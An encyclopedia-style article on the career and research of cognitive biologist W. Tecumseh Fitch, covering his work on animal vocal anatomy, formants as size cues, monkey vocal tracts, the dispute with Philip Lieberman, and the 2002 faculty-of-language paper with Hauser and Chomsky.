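# W. Tecumseh Fitch: career and work, from Brown University to cognitive biology in Vienna

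## Who is Tecumseh Fitch, and how did he get from Brown University to Vienna?

W. Tecumseh Fitch (born 1963) is an American biologist and cognitive scientist who studies how speech, language and music evolved. Since June 2009 he has been professor of cognitive biology at the University of Vienna. Cognitive biology is the study of perception, memory, learning and thought as evolved biological functions, in any species. Fitch has published on elephants, koalas, frogs and alligators as well as on people. Part of his work is in bioacoustics, the study of how animals produce, transmit and perceive sound. In the rest he asks which of the abilities behind human language and music other animals have too. In 2002 he published a much-debated paper on the language faculty with the psychologist Marc Hauser and the linguist Noam Chomsky, and in 2010 he published a book, *The Evolution of Language*.

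### Two degrees from Brown

Fitch was born in Boston, grew up among the forests and wildlife of Pennsylvania, and wanted early on to be a scientist, according to scilog's *What do animals talk and think about?*, a profile from the Austrian Science Fund. He is named after an ancestor, the American Civil War general William Tecumseh Sherman. He earned a BA in biology in 1986 and a PhD in cognitive and linguistic sciences in 1994, both from Brown University. His supervisor was Philip Lieberman, who held that apes cannot talk because their throats have the wrong shape. Fitch at first assumed Lieberman was right but later spent years arguing against him.

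He also worked in business for a time. In its short biography of him, the National Academy of Sciences, the American honorary society for scientists, mentions a biotechnology patent and a company he started, but names neither the invention nor the company. It places both before his postdoctoral work, so they could date from before his doctorate or from the two years after it.

Fitch took a doctorate in cognitive science, an unusual choice for someone who meant to keep working as a biologist. He explained why in *Evolution of Cognition & Communication*, a 2023 interview for The PrimateCast, a Kyoto University podcast. The obvious choice was behavioural ecology or sociobiology, but everybody there already thought in evolutionary terms. He chose cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by several disciplines, because evolutionary thinking was not established there. From Howard Gardner's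 history of the field, *The Mind's New Science*, he took the point that psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers, anthropologists and some early neuroscientists had set it up. Nobody from ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, had been at the meetings, and a discipline's traditions are slow to change once established. Even so, Fitch was surprised to hear from Chomsky that he had been reading the ethologists Niko Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz in the 1950s, and that they helped to inspire his idea of universal grammar, an inborn framework common to all human languages.

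Fitch gave behaviourism as another cause. Behaviourists explained what people and animals do by stimuli and rewards, without referring to minds. By the mid-1970s, he said, researchers had given that up for humans, but for animals "that game is still not over". Scientists must still rule out every behaviourist explanation, even one that needs ten unlikely steps of reinforcement, before they credit an animal with a thought. The zoologist Donald Griffin, whom Fitch knew, called this attitude "mentophobia". Fitch recalled a psychologist who found the idea of fish having minds absurd.

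Fitch sees the beginnings of a mind in any animal that has abstractions standing between what it senses and what it does. He includes fish, since they recognise individuals, find their way around and remember things, and he also includes honeybees. He is open-minded about flies and flatworms but thinks the case for them is harder to make. His criterion is more a definition than a finding, and a behaviourist could accept every fact about the fish and still decline to say that they have minds. But it explains why he counts emotion and reward as part of cognition, where many people think first of chess and mathematics.

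Fitch was looking back over some thirty years in that interview, so he may remember his reasons as neater than they were. But his early papers fit his account. Within a few years of his doctorate, he was publishing on rhesus macaques and whooping cranes, which few cognitive scientists at the time would have considered part of their field.

### The comparative method

Fitch found that cognitive science lacked the comparative method, in which biologists infer how a trait evolved from its distribution across living species. Thoughts and calls do not fossilise, so biologists have to reconstruct their history from living animals. Lorenz, for example, compared the courtship displays of many duck species and used the pattern of similarities to work out how the displays had evolved.

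Two species can resemble each other through homology or convergent evolution. A homologous trait is one that both species inherited from a common ancestor. Fitch's example is drumming. Chimpanzees, gorillas and humans all make percussive sounds with their bodies, and the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor did too. In convergent evolution, also called analogy, a similar trait evolves separately in different lineages. Fitch's example is dancing. Some parrots move in time to music, as people do, but they are very distant relatives of ours, and many closer relatives, such as dogs, do not dance. It is more likely that the ability evolved twice than that the remote common ancestor of parrots and humans had it and nearly all of its other descendants lost it.

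Homology helps biologists date a trait. A trait that humans share with chimpanzees is probably older than the split between the two, and one they share with fish is far older. Convergence is often more useful for working out why a trait evolved. A trait that many species inherited from one ancestor evolved only once, and that single event could have had any number of causes. If the trait evolved separately in five or six unrelated lineages, biologists can look for what those lineages had in common. Fitch admits that even some biologists need persuading, but he considers convergence "just as powerful a tool" as homology, which is why he spends so much time on birds in his work on human language.

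The method depends on knowing which species can do what, and that knowledge is incomplete. Fitch pointed out in the same interview that hardly anyone has checked whether otters, beavers or muskrats can learn new sounds. He expects that there are several more vocal learners nobody has noticed, and each one could change the pattern.

Fitch uses the method to criticize evolutionary psychology, whose practitioners tend to explain the human mind by the conditions of the Pleistocene, the ice-age epoch when our genus did much of its evolving. He thinks this explanation leaves out most of the mind's evolutionary history, though he does not call it false. Most of our mental apparatus is much older than the Pleistocene, and our neurons are of the same kind as a jellyfish's. He also only partly agrees with Charles Darwin, who held that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. When Fitch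 compares the brains of a lamprey, a modern bony fish, an alligator and a mammal, he sees gradual change but also transitions, like water turning to ice. He says it is a matter of taste whether to call such a transition a difference of kind.

### Harvard, Berlin, St Andrews and Leipzig

From 1996 to 2000 Fitch held a postdoctoral fellowship in the speech science programme of Harvard and MIT. He later wrote, in the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's *W. Tecumseh Fitch, Ph.D*, that as a graduate student he had been "amazed by how little was known about animal sound production", whereas human speech was thoroughly understood. He used the fellowship to apply some of the basic questions about human speech to animals, and found deep similarities.

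The University of Vienna's *Tecumseh Fitch*, a profile written for a doctoral programme, gives the most detailed dates for what came next. It lists him as a lecturer in biology and psychology at Harvard from 1999 to 2002, so the lectureship began before the fellowship ended. In 2002 and 2003 he was a visiting fellow at the Wissenschaftskolleg in Berlin, which the university calls the European Institute for Advanced Study. The institute gives scholars a year to work on a project of their own, and his was a book on how vertebrates produce sound. In April 2003 he gave a colloquium there on the evolution of language, a topic he said scholars had long considered disreputable. He based his case for taking it seriously on the comparative method, with evidence "from lungfish to lions".

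From 2003 to 2008 he was a reader, a senior British grade just below full professor, in the School of Psychology at the University of St Andrews in Scotland. In 2005 and 2006 he was also a visiting professor at the University of Leipzig. The National Academy of Sciences lists Leipzig among his honours, as an honorary professorship called the Leibniz Professorship. Both descriptions probably refer to the same appointment. The Academy also lists an honorary professorship at St Andrews, which is not in the Vienna profile. That profile has no entry between the end of the readership in 2008 and his arrival in Vienna in June 2009.

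### A department for cognitive biology

Fitch came to Vienna to found a department. In the PrimateCast interview, he said he founded it in 2009 with Ludwig Huber and Thomas Bugnyar, who both study animal cognition. The Vienna Business Agency wrote in *How Vienna became the center of cognitive biology* (2025) that colleagues invited Fitch and the university then created a department for his field because of his brilliance. Fitch's own account is more reliable, since the agency exists to promote the city.

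Fitch liked that the Department of Cognitive Biology was part of the biology faculty. He has described himself as "always an outsider in cognitive science", and his colleagues here were biologists who mainly studied cognition. The department describes its programme in *Department of Behavioral & Cognitive Biology*, an entry on dasGehirn.info, a German website about the brain. Its researchers follow Tinbergen, who advised biologists to study any trait from four sides. For birdsong, this means asking how it works (the vocal organ, the nerves, the hormones), how it develops in the young bird, what it is good for, and how it evolved from the sounds of earlier species. The researchers combine fieldwork with controlled laboratory experiments, and they accept mental concepts as explanations of animal behaviour. They want to "help complete the cognitive revolution", which freed the study of humans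 from behaviourism but only partly freed the study of animals.

Almost at once, the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research, awarded Fitch an Advanced Grant, a type it reserves for senior scientists, for a project called "The Syntax of the Mind" (SOMACCA). Fabio Disconzi's *SOMACCA*, a copy of the EU's grant record, lists the sum as 1,957,598 euros and the term as 1 September 2009 to 31 August 2014. According to the university, the grant paid for five postdocs and six doctoral students and led to more than 80 publications. The Vienna Business Agency says the grant let Fitch build a research group quickly.

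The project's *Final Report Summary*, published on the EU research database CORDIS, describes the main aim as finding out which of the mechanisms involved in language other animals share and, by elimination, which they do not. To do this, Fitch's team borrowed formal language theory, a branch of mathematics that ranks systems of rules by the patterns they can generate. They also borrowed a technique called artificial grammar learning, in which the experimenter exposes a person or an animal to sequences that follow an invented rule, then tests whether the subject can tell new sequences that obey the rule from ones that break it. On the project's University of Vienna website, *SOMACCA*, the team called the work comparative in two senses, because it compared language with music and visual art in humans, and humans with other animals.

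The researchers used visual patterns for practical as much as artistic reasons. A listener may miss the pattern in a melody because they have forgotten the beginning, whereas a tiling or quilt pattern stays in view. By generating sounds and pictures from the same rules, the researchers could vary how much short-term memory a task required. They worked with chimpanzees, marmosets, squirrel monkeys, crows and their relatives, parrots, pigeons and alligators, and chose the species partly to see whether relative brain size made a difference.

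The Vienna Cognitive Science Hub came later. Fitch had noticed that the university had plenty of good cognitive scientists, but that they rarely worked together because its departments are scattered across the city. Biologists and psychologists dominate the hub, which also includes linguists, philosophers, computer scientists and art historians. It has a master's programme but is an administrative unit, not a department. Fitch cares more about his department, which he calls his "real baby".

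That department has since grown and is now called the Department of Behavioral and Cognitive Biology. Fitch was its deputy head as of April 2026, according to his entry in the University of Vienna's staff directory, *Univ.-Prof. William Tecumseh Sherman Fitch, PhD*. In May 2025 the entry also listed him as deputy head of the hub, but the newer version does not. He teaches courses on evolution, bioacoustics, the biology of cognition, and data analysis for biologists.

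### Honours and a second grant

On 29 April 2025 the National Academy of Sciences (2025) announced Fitch's election as one of 120 new members. He was the only scientist from Austria elected in that round (University of Vienna, *Tecumseh Fitch elected to National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). The Academy put him in its anthropology section, with psychology and cognitive science as his secondary field. He is also a fellow of the Association for Psychological Science, and in 2017 the Psychonomic Society, an American association of experimental psychologists, gave him its Clifford Morgan award for best article.

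In June 2026 he won a second ERC Advanced Grant, worth 2.5 million euros. The whole round awarded 838 million euros to 319 researchers, according to the European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants* (2026). His new project, METRA, is about metre, the arrangement of strong and weak beats in music, speech and dance. Beats group into bars and bars into longer phrases, so a metrical rhythm has units inside larger units, much as a sentence does. According to the University of Vienna's *Tecumseh Fitch receives ERC Advanced Grant* (2026), Fitch proposes that this hierarchy is simpler than the one in grammar, so other animals are more likely to share it. He plans to look for it in birds, primates and sea lions. In humans, his team will record brain activity during speech, music and dance, and will compare speech across languages using electroglottography, which tracks the vocal folds through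 electrodes on the neck.

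## How do animals make their calls, and could a monkey's throat produce speech?

A mammal makes a call in two steps. First, air from the lungs repeatedly pushes the vocal folds of the larynx apart and they spring back together, which breaks the airflow into puffs. The number of puffs per second sets the pitch. The sound then passes through the vocal tract, the airway above the larynx (throat, mouth and nose), which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. The frequencies that get through best are the tract's resonances, called formants. People shift their formants by moving the tongue, lips and jaw, so a listener can tell "see" from "do" even when a singer holds both on the same note. Phoneticians call this the source-filter theory.

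The simplest model of a vocal tract is a straight tube of even width, closed at the larynx and open at the lips. Air cannot move at the closed end and moves most freely at the open end, so the tube resonates when it holds a quarter of a sound wave, or three quarters, or five quarters. If L is the length of the tube and c the speed of sound, the formants are

F(n) = (2n − 1)c / 4L

and neighbouring formants lie c/2L apart. In the warm, moist air of the throat, c is about 350 metres per second. A tube of 17.5 cm, roughly the length of a man's vocal tract, therefore has formants at 500, 1500 and 2500 Hz, spaced 1000 Hz apart. A 10 cm tube has them at 875, 2625 and 4375 Hz, with a spacing of 1750 Hz. A real vocal tract bends and narrows, which moves single formants up or down, but the average spacing still depends mainly on length.

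### Formants as a cue to body size

Fitch built his doctoral thesis on that relation. Large animals tend to have long vocal tracts, so a listener that can hear how closely the formants are spaced could judge the size of a caller it cannot see. Fitch (1994), in *Vocal Tract Length Perception and the Evolution of Language*, first tested this on people by playing them computer-generated vowels and asking how big the "speaker" was. Their answers depended on the length of the simulated vocal tract and on other cues.

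Fitch's next experiments addressed the old question of why, in many languages, words for small things contain the vowel of "beet" more often than chance predicts, and words for large things contain the vowels of "boat" or "boot". Speakers lengthen the vocal tract when they say "boot", partly by pushing out their lips. Fitch found that listeners heard this lengthening as an increase in the speaker's size. A control experiment ruled out other acoustic causes and learned associations with words.

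For the last part he filmed captive saki monkeys, a South American species. They pushed out their lips, lengthening the vocal tract, during the same behaviours in which they raised their fur, which makes them look bigger. Fitch suggested that the opposite movement, pulling the lips back, might explain the origin of the primate fear grimace and the human smile. The saki data are only a correlation and do not show that any monkey was fooled.

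He also warned that the source-filter theory might not apply to other species. It treats the larynx and the vocal tract as independent, which works well for men's voices and less well for those of women and children. In a trumpet, the tube largely determines how the player's lips vibrate. Nobody knew where most vertebrates fell between independence and this kind of strong influence.

Fitch studied 23 rhesus macaques of various sizes and published the results in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in 1997. He measured the length of each animal's vocal tract from radiographs, recorded the same animals' threat calls and extracted the formants by computer. He then calculated the average spacing between neighbouring formants, which he named formant dispersion. It correlated closely with both vocal tract length and body size. Bigger monkeys had formants that were closer together.

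Before this, many biologists had assumed that a deep voice indicated a big animal. But vocal folds are soft tissue and can grow out of proportion to the rest of the body. Male koalas have an extra pair outside the larynx that gives them the pitch of an animal the size of an elephant, according to *Volitional exaggeration of body size through fundamental and formant frequency modulation*. The skull and neck put tighter limits on the vocal tract. The 23 macaques differed widely in size, so the correlation could have come mostly from differences between young and grown animals. Later work removes much of that doubt. *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations*, a 2025 review, credits the macaque study as the first evidence of the link and reports that dozens of other mammals show it, even when researchers control for sex and age.

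Fitch's idea has held up better than his measure, formant dispersion, which averages the gaps between neighboring formants. This average depends only on the lowest and highest formants. For three formants, it is (F3 − F1)/2, so an error in F1 or F3 directly affects the result. Suppose a caller with a 17.5 cm vocal tract opens its jaw and raises its first formant from 500 to 700 Hz. Formant dispersion falls from 1000 to 900 Hz, which implies a tract of 19.4 cm. In a 2003 study of red deer, David Reby and Karen McComb instead fitted a line through all the formants. For the same caller, their method gives a spacing of about 1011 Hz and a tract of 17.3 cm, much nearer the true length. Many researchers have since used it in place of Fitch's average.

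Animals also attend to formants. Fitch helped show that female koalas prefer bellows whose formants indicate a larger male, and that red deer stags use formants to assess rivals. If listeners judge size this way, a caller benefits from a vocal tract that is long for its body size.

### The descended larynx

An adult human's larynx sits lower in the throat than that of most mammals, which makes us more likely to choke. For decades biologists thought this arrangement was unique to humans and had evolved for speech, since no other benefit seemed to justify the risk. Philip Lieberman, Fitch's supervisor, supplied the acoustic argument for this idea. As a child grows, the root of the tongue descends into the throat and pulls the larynx down with it. About half of the tongue then lies flat in the mouth and half stands upright in the throat, with the two halves meeting at roughly a right angle.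 A speaker can move this bent tongue to widen one half of the vocal tract while narrowing the other. A monkey's tongue is flat and lies almost entirely in its mouth.

In 2001 Fitch and Reby reported that red deer and fallow deer stags have a permanently low larynx too, and pull it down further towards the breastbone when they call. In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution*, Fitch recalled that the finding surprised them both. Other researchers have since found a low larynx in several gazelles and all the big cats. None of these animals makes anything like speech, so a low larynx must be able to evolve for a reason other than speech.

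Fitch suggested that the larynx may have descended to make animals sound larger. By the tube formula, a stag that lengthens its vocal tract by a third brings its formants a quarter closer together and sounds like a larger stag. Human males partly fit this pattern. Their larynx drops a second time at puberty and ends up a full vertebra lower than a woman's. But according to *The evolution of acoustic size exaggeration in terrestrial mammals*, a man's vocal tract is shorter than expected for a land mammal of about 75 kg, perhaps because the human face has shrunk. A lower larynx could still have made some men sound bigger than others, even though men as a group do not sound large for their weight.

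The deer show that biologists cannot infer speech from a low larynx alone, but speech may still have shaped the human vocal tract. Lieberman objected that the stag's larynx descends while its tongue stays anchored in the mouth, so the animal gains no new vowels. The objection is sound and still current, and *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* repeats it for the big cats. To answer it, Fitch had to find out what a vocal tract with a flat tongue can do.

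### The X-ray model of a macaque

Lieberman and two colleagues had addressed that question in 1969. They filled a dead monkey's vocal tract with plaster, calculated what sounds a tube of that shape would make, and varied the shape in the ways they thought a living monkey could. They concluded that its range of vowels was "quite restricted".

In *Monkey vocal tracts are speech-ready*, Fitch, de Boer and colleagues (2016) used living animals instead. The neuroscientist Asif Ghazanfar's team at Princeton made X-ray videos of three macaques, as The New York Times (2016) reported. The monkeys cooed and grunted at fruit, ate it, and smacked their lips when another monkey came into the room. The researchers picked 99 stills, traced the outline of the vocal tract in each, built a three-dimensional computer model from each outline and calculated its formants.

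The estimated range of possible sounds was eight times as large as the 1969 estimate. The team chose five vowels from this range, because five is the most common number in the world's languages. The vowels were as far apart as possible and close to those in "bit", "bet", "bat", "but" and "bought". Listeners could tell synthetic versions apart most of the time. The researchers also used the model to synthesize a monkey saying "Will you marry me?", which is easy to understand, though less clear than a woman saying the same sentence. They concluded that human speech required changes in the brain's wiring rather than in the throat.

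Their evidence is much stronger for vowels, which were the subject of the listening test, than for consonants. The team wrote that a macaque could easily manage p, b, k, g, h, m and w. This is plausible, since those sounds need little more than closing the lips or raising the back of the tongue. Anna Barney, a speech scientist at the University of Southampton, told the newspaper that monkeys are "vowel-ready, not speech-ready", though she found the work persuasive on the whole.

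### The dispute with Lieberman

Lieberman was not persuaded. He thought Fitch had replicated the 1969 study, because the macaque's vowels again did not include those of "see", "do" and "ma". In *Comment on “Monkey vocal tracts are speech-ready”*, Lieberman (2017) gave two reasons why these three vowels matter.

The first comes from the phonetician Kenneth Stevens, who called them quantal vowels. A speaker can misplace the tongue slightly and still produce nearly the same sound. Two formants also move close together and form a strong peak, so the vowel stands out. Lieberman compared quantal vowels to saturated colours and other vowels to pastels.

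His second reason is that people's vocal tracts differ in length, so one person's "bet" can have the same formants as another's "bat". A listener has to correct for the speaker's size, and Lieberman argued that the vowel of "see" is the best guide because only one shape of the tract can produce it. He cited a 1952 experiment in which listeners identified vowels spoken by 76 people without being told who was talking. In more than 10,000 trials, they made two errors on the vowel of "see" and hundreds on the kinds of vowel a monkey could make.

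Fitch, de Boer and colleagues (2017) replied in *Response to Lieberman on “Monkey vocal tracts are speech-ready”* that they had never shown the three vowels to be impossible for a macaque. They had modelled only the positions they saw, and monkeys have no reason to hold their mouths in the position for "see". One of the model's vowels was very close to that of "ma". They added that the vocal tracts of all species have positions where small errors hardly matter. The third, fourth and fifth formants reveal a speaker's size whatever the vowel, and koalas and deer judge size from bellows and roars. Here Fitch was drawing on his own work since his thesis.

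The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Lieberman had argued since 1971 that Neanderthals talked, only less clearly than we do, and that speech took changes in both brain and anatomy. He had never claimed that an animal without a human throat must be mute. Fitch was mainly disputing a cruder claim found in textbooks, one of which states that a chimpanzee's vocal tract makes speech "essentially impossible". Both men agreed that a monkey with a human brain could talk. Fitch thought its speech would be "no worse than a foreign accent", while Lieberman told Science News, in *Monkeys have vocal tools, but not brains, to talk like humans*, that it would sound indistinct.

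Fitch is right about the textbook claim. Five distinguishable vowels are enough for a large vocabulary, and many languages use only three. Nearly all languages use the vowels of "see", "do" and "ma", but this does not show that speech needs them, since those languages all developed among people who could already make them. Lieberman's point about clarity still holds. The five test vowels came from a single model monkey, whereas listeners in the 1952 experiment heard 76 different voices in mixed order. Nobody has run that test with many different synthetic monkey voices.

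Lieberman also pointed out an inconsistency in his former student's work. In 2010, Fitch and Bart de Boer had found fatal flaws in computer models by Louis-Jean Boë's group, which seemed to show that anatomy hardly matters for speech. In 2016, they cited the same models as evidence that the importance of anatomy had been exaggerated. In their reply to Lieberman, they repeated that Boë's models were flawed and added that Lieberman's were too, but they did not explain why they had cited Boë's.

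Boë, Berthommier and colleagues (2017) have since analysed the calls of real baboons in *Evidence of a Vocalic Proto-System in the Baboon*, and found five vowel-like sounds, one resembling the vowel of "do", despite the animals' high larynx. They traced this ability back some 25 million years, to the last common ancestor of baboons and humans. However, simulations in *Sketches of chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) hoo’s* suggest that a chimpanzee can produce vowels like ours in a different way, by pushing its lips far out without moving its tongue as a human does. Frédéric Berthommier, a co-author of the baboon study, later used a new model of the vocal tract in *Monkey Vocal Tracts Are Not So “Speech Ready”* (2020) to challenge the strong conclusions drawn from the macaque model about what monkeys could articulate.

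Specialists remain divided. *Biomechanical and Cortical Control of Tongue Movements During Chewing and Swallowing* agrees with Fitch and attributes the origin of speech to changes in how the brain controls the tongue and larynx. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution*, from 2025, still says that the reshaped human vocal tract is widely regarded as an adaptation for speech. Both views can be true if our ancestors began to talk with an ape-like throat and natural selection then improved it.

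### Animals that learn new sounds

If the throat does not keep monkeys from speaking, the most likely obstacle is a lack of vocal production learning, the ability to hear a new sound and learn to produce it. A dog that learns to bark on command does not show this ability, because it would have had the same bark without training. Monkeys show little sign of it. Humans, whales, dolphins, seals, elephants and some bats can learn new sounds, as can songbirds, parrots and hummingbirds. These animals are scattered across the family tree, so the ability must have evolved several times, which makes it a good case for the comparative method.

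The most famous learner in Fitch's argument is Hoover, an orphaned harbour seal that a family in Maine raised in the early 1970s. Hoover later lived at the New England Aquarium in Boston, where he startled visitors with phrases such as "Hello there" and "Get outta here" in a gruff New England accent. His case shows that a mammal can produce recognisable English without a human vocal tract, though there was no reason to think he understood what he said. He was only one animal, and no scientist had controlled what he heard as a pup. In 2019, Amanda Stansbury and Vincent Janik provided experimental evidence by training three grey seals to copy the formants of human vowels.

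In 2012 Fitch, Angela Stoeger and other scientists described Koshik, an Asian elephant in a South Korean zoo who imitated five Korean words. He did this by putting his trunk in his mouth, which changed the shape of his vocal tract. Although an elephant's anatomy is even less like ours than a monkey's, Korean speakers recognised the words.

Fitch looks for the explanation in neural connections. In humans, some neurons run directly from the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement, to the brainstem cells that drive the muscles of the larynx. Monkeys have few or no such connections, but songbirds have a comparable pathway. His explanation fits the evidence, but the evidence does not prove that the connections cause the ability, because the brains of these species differ in many other ways. Fitch is more categorical about anatomy. In *Sequence and hierarchy in vocal rhythms and phonology*,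 he calls the descended larynx a "red herring" in explaining why other primates lack complex vocal learning.

The primatologist Adriano Lameira accepts that a monkey's throat could produce speech but thinks it is too early to dismiss the vocal abilities of the primate brain. He told Science News that apes can learn new calls containing sounds similar to vowels and consonants, which takes some control of the vocal tract. If he is right, our ancestors may have extended an ability that other apes partly have.

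### Inside the larynx

Much of Fitch's other work on sound concerns the source rather than the filter. Elephants call at frequencies below 20 Hz, too low for people to hear, and biologists had two explanations for how they do it. The vocal folds might vibrate in the airstream as ours do, only more slowly because they are so large. Or the brain might signal the muscles of the larynx to twitch for each pulse, as most researchers believed happens in a purring cat. In 2012 Christian Herbst, Fitch and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had blown warm, moist air through the larynx of an elephant that had died in a Berlin zoo. The folds vibrated at about 16 Hz without any nerve signals, so airflow must be enough to produce such low frequencies.

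In 2023 Herbst, Fitch and colleagues did the same with cats, the standard example of the twitching mechanism. All eight larynges, taken from cats that vets had put down because of terminal illness, vibrated at 25 to 30 Hz, the range of a purr. The researchers also found pads of connective tissue in the vocal folds, which may slow the vibration by adding weight. The result is less decisive than the elephant one, because earlier researchers had recorded rhythmic bursts of activity in the laryngeal muscles of purring cats. A live cat may use both mechanisms.

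Primates have unusually variable larynges. In *Rapid evolution of the primate larynx?*, Bowling, Dunn, Fitch and colleagues (2020) compared scans from 55 species and found that the larynx evolved faster in primates than in carnivores, and that it is larger in primates relative to body size. Fitch also worked on a study of vocal membranes, led by Takeshi Nishimura and published in *Science* in 2022. These membranes are thin ribbons of tissue along the edges of the vocal folds. Humans have lost them, but every other primate in the sample of more than forty species has them. They help a monkey call loudly and at high pitch, but they also make its voice prone to sudden breaks and roughness. The team argued that humans have a steadier voice without them, which makes the formants easier for listeners to follow.

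Nishimura's team called the loss an adaptation for speech, which seems to conflict with the 2016 claim that speech needed changes in the brain and not in vocal anatomy. Fitch can hold both views, because he wrote in the reply to Lieberman that anatomical changes had affected the details of human speech but were not what made it possible. The loss is well established, since humans are the only exception in the sample, but the reason for it is harder to prove because it happened only once.

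In 2025 Herbst, Fitch and colleagues reported that keeping the membranes lets monkeys make jumps in pitch up to five times as large as a human's. They studied howler, capuchin, squirrel and spider monkeys at a wildlife sanctuary in Bolivia and found that the animals make these jumps by switching abruptly between vibrating their vocal folds and vibrating the membranes, much as a yodeller switches between chest voice and falsetto.

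## What did the 2002 paper with Hauser and Chomsky claim, and what have animal experiments shown?

Besides being poor at learning new sounds, monkeys may be unable to handle grammar, which is the subject of Fitch's best-known paper.

Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch began *The Faculty of Language* (2002) by pointing out that researchers often misunderstand each other's arguments because some use "language" for the whole human communication system and others for an abstract core of grammar. They therefore proposed two terms. The faculty of language in the broad sense (FLB) includes all the mental and bodily abilities that language uses, such as controlling the voice, telling sounds apart and forming concepts, whether or not other animals have them. The faculty of language in the narrow sense (FLN) is whatever part of FLB occurs only in humans and only in language.

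Their candidate for FLN was recursion, which means building a structure by placing units inside units of the same kind, without a fixed limit. In "The mouse the cat chased ran", one clause (the cat chased) sits inside another (the mouse ran). A speaker could put another clause inside the inner one, and so on. Listeners soon lose track, but Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch attributed this to limits on memory, not grammar. Because of recursion there is no longest sentence, just as there is no largest whole number.

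Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch proposed, as a tentative hypothesis, that most or all of FLB rests on mechanisms we share with other animals, and that FLN comprises only recursion and its links to sound and meaning. This differed from two established views. Some researchers held that every part of the language faculty, including grammar, has a counterpart in animal communication that goes back to a common ancestor. Others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Ray Jackendoff, saw language as a complex adaptation, comparable to the eye, that evolved by natural selection in the human line.

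Many readers disliked one consequence of this claim. Biologists invoke natural selection to explain intricate organs, but a single simple operation like recursion may need no such explanation. Recursion could have arisen as a by-product of something else, or evolved for navigation, numbers or keeping track of relationships. If so, biologists had been wrong to look for it in animal calls.

Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch used number learning as one of their examples. Researchers have taught chimpanzees the numerals up to nine, but the apes took as long to learn each new numeral as the one before. Children learn "one", "two" and "three" slowly and then grasp that the list goes on. The three authors noted that the comparison is not quite fair, because children learn to recite the list before they know what the words mean, whereas the chimpanzees learned the meanings one at a time.

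The distinction between FLB and FLN is a definition, so no experiment can refute it. It is useful because anyone who calls language unique to humans then has to say which part they mean. The claim that FLN contains only recursion is an empirical proposal and could be false. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch blurred the definition and the empirical claim in 2002, when they first defined FLN as the computational system of grammar and then proposed that it was unique to humans. They later admitted that the term had served "dual duties".

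### The exchange with Pinker and Jackendoff

Pinker and Jackendoff (2005), in *The faculty of language*, accepted the distinction and rejected the proposal. Words were one of their main counterexamples. An ordinary speaker knows about 50,000 of them, more than a hundred times as many as anyone has claimed for a trained ape. Words also carry grammatical information that other facts lack. For instance, "devour" needs an object and "dine" cannot take one. The 2002 paper had suggested that children may learn words by general-purpose means, because in one experiment they remembered a new word and a new fact equally well. Pinker and Jackendoff replied that words and facts could share a memory system and still differ in other ways.

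Pinker and Jackendoff made a similar point about speech. Trained animals can tell two syllables apart, but human listeners can pick words out of continuous speech, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, whatever the speaker's age or accent. People are also rather bad at imitating most noises, yet every healthy child reproduces the sounds of its own language. Pinker and Jackendoff thought this suggested an ability to learn speech in particular.

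Their other big example was phonology, which the 2002 paper had left out. Phonology is the system by which a language patterns its sounds. English speakers, for example, pronounce the past-tense ending differently in "walked", "jogged" and "patted" without thinking about it. Phonology produces endless new sequences from a few dozen sounds, but without recursion, because a syllable can't contain another syllable.

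Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky (2005), in *The evolution of the language faculty*, answered that nearly all of this belongs to FLB. Songbirds and seals imitate sounds, people imitate melodies, music has rhythm and phrasing much as speech does, and dogs and parrots can link a sound to an object. None of these abilities is both unique to humans and specific to language, so none counts against a proposal about FLN. Pinker and Jackendoff had also suggested that some languages might lack recursion. The supposed example was the language of the Pirahã, an Amazonian people. Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky replied that a Pirahã child would learn Portuguese as easily as any other child.

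In their reply, Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky also conceded that they had misreported the word-learning experiment, which showed only that some of the mechanisms involved are not specific to language. They agreed that phonology is hierarchical without being recursive. They took it for granted that natural selection had shaped language as a whole, partly for communication. They also allowed that FLN might be empty, with only the combination of language's parts unique to humans.

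In *The nature of the language faculty and its implications for evolution*, Jackendoff and Pinker (2005) identified a weakness in this defence. If any resemblance to an animal ability is enough to put a trait in FLB, FLN will be almost empty whatever biologists discover, because evolution rarely creates a trait from nothing. They preferred to count as special any ability that evolution had substantially remodelled for language. They also noticed that within a single paragraph of the reply, recursion went from the only component of FLN to a significant one, and then to one among possible others.

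As evidence of recursion outside language, they printed a picture of small crosses grouped into pairs, the pairs into clusters, the clusters into squares, and so on, in a pattern that could continue forever. But they agreed that no known animal communication system has true recursion.

Pinker and Jackendoff were right to object to the word "only". Under the strict definition, no evidence about words or speech can count against the proposal, but it then leaves open how much else had to change before our ancestors could talk. Experiments can still test the narrower question of whether any other animal can handle nested structure.

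### The tamarin experiment

In a study for *Science*, Fitch and Hauser (2004) had already compared two kinds of rule from the bottom of Chomsky's ranking of grammars. In a finite-state grammar, what may come next depends only on the current state, so a listener needs very little memory. A phrase-structure grammar can put strings inside strings, so a listener has to keep track of what is still unfinished. All human languages need some rules of this more powerful kind.

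The subjects were 20 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. The researchers recorded eight syllables in a woman's voice (A) and eight in a man's voice (B), about an octave lower. Ten monkeys heard strings from one grammar, in which the voices alternated (ABAB or ABABAB). The other ten heard strings from the second grammar, in which A syllables were followed by an equal number of B syllables (AABB or AAABBB). They listened in their home cages for 20 minutes one evening to 60 different strings in random order.

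The next morning each monkey went alone into a sound chamber. It heard two more minutes of the same strings while eating treats, and then eight new ones, four that fitted the pattern and four that broke it. The experimenter started each string when the monkey was looking down and away from the loudspeaker. Observers who didn't know which string was playing then judged from the video whether the monkey turned to look. The experimenters assumed that a monkey looks more often when it hears something unexpected.

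The monkeys that had heard alternating voices looked at 72% of the violations and 34% of the strings that fitted the pattern. Nine of the ten looked more at violations. The monkeys that had heard blocks looked at 29% of violations and 31% of fitting strings, so they apparently noticed no difference. University students who had listened for less than three minutes classified 93% of test strings correctly for the alternating pattern and 85% for the blocks.

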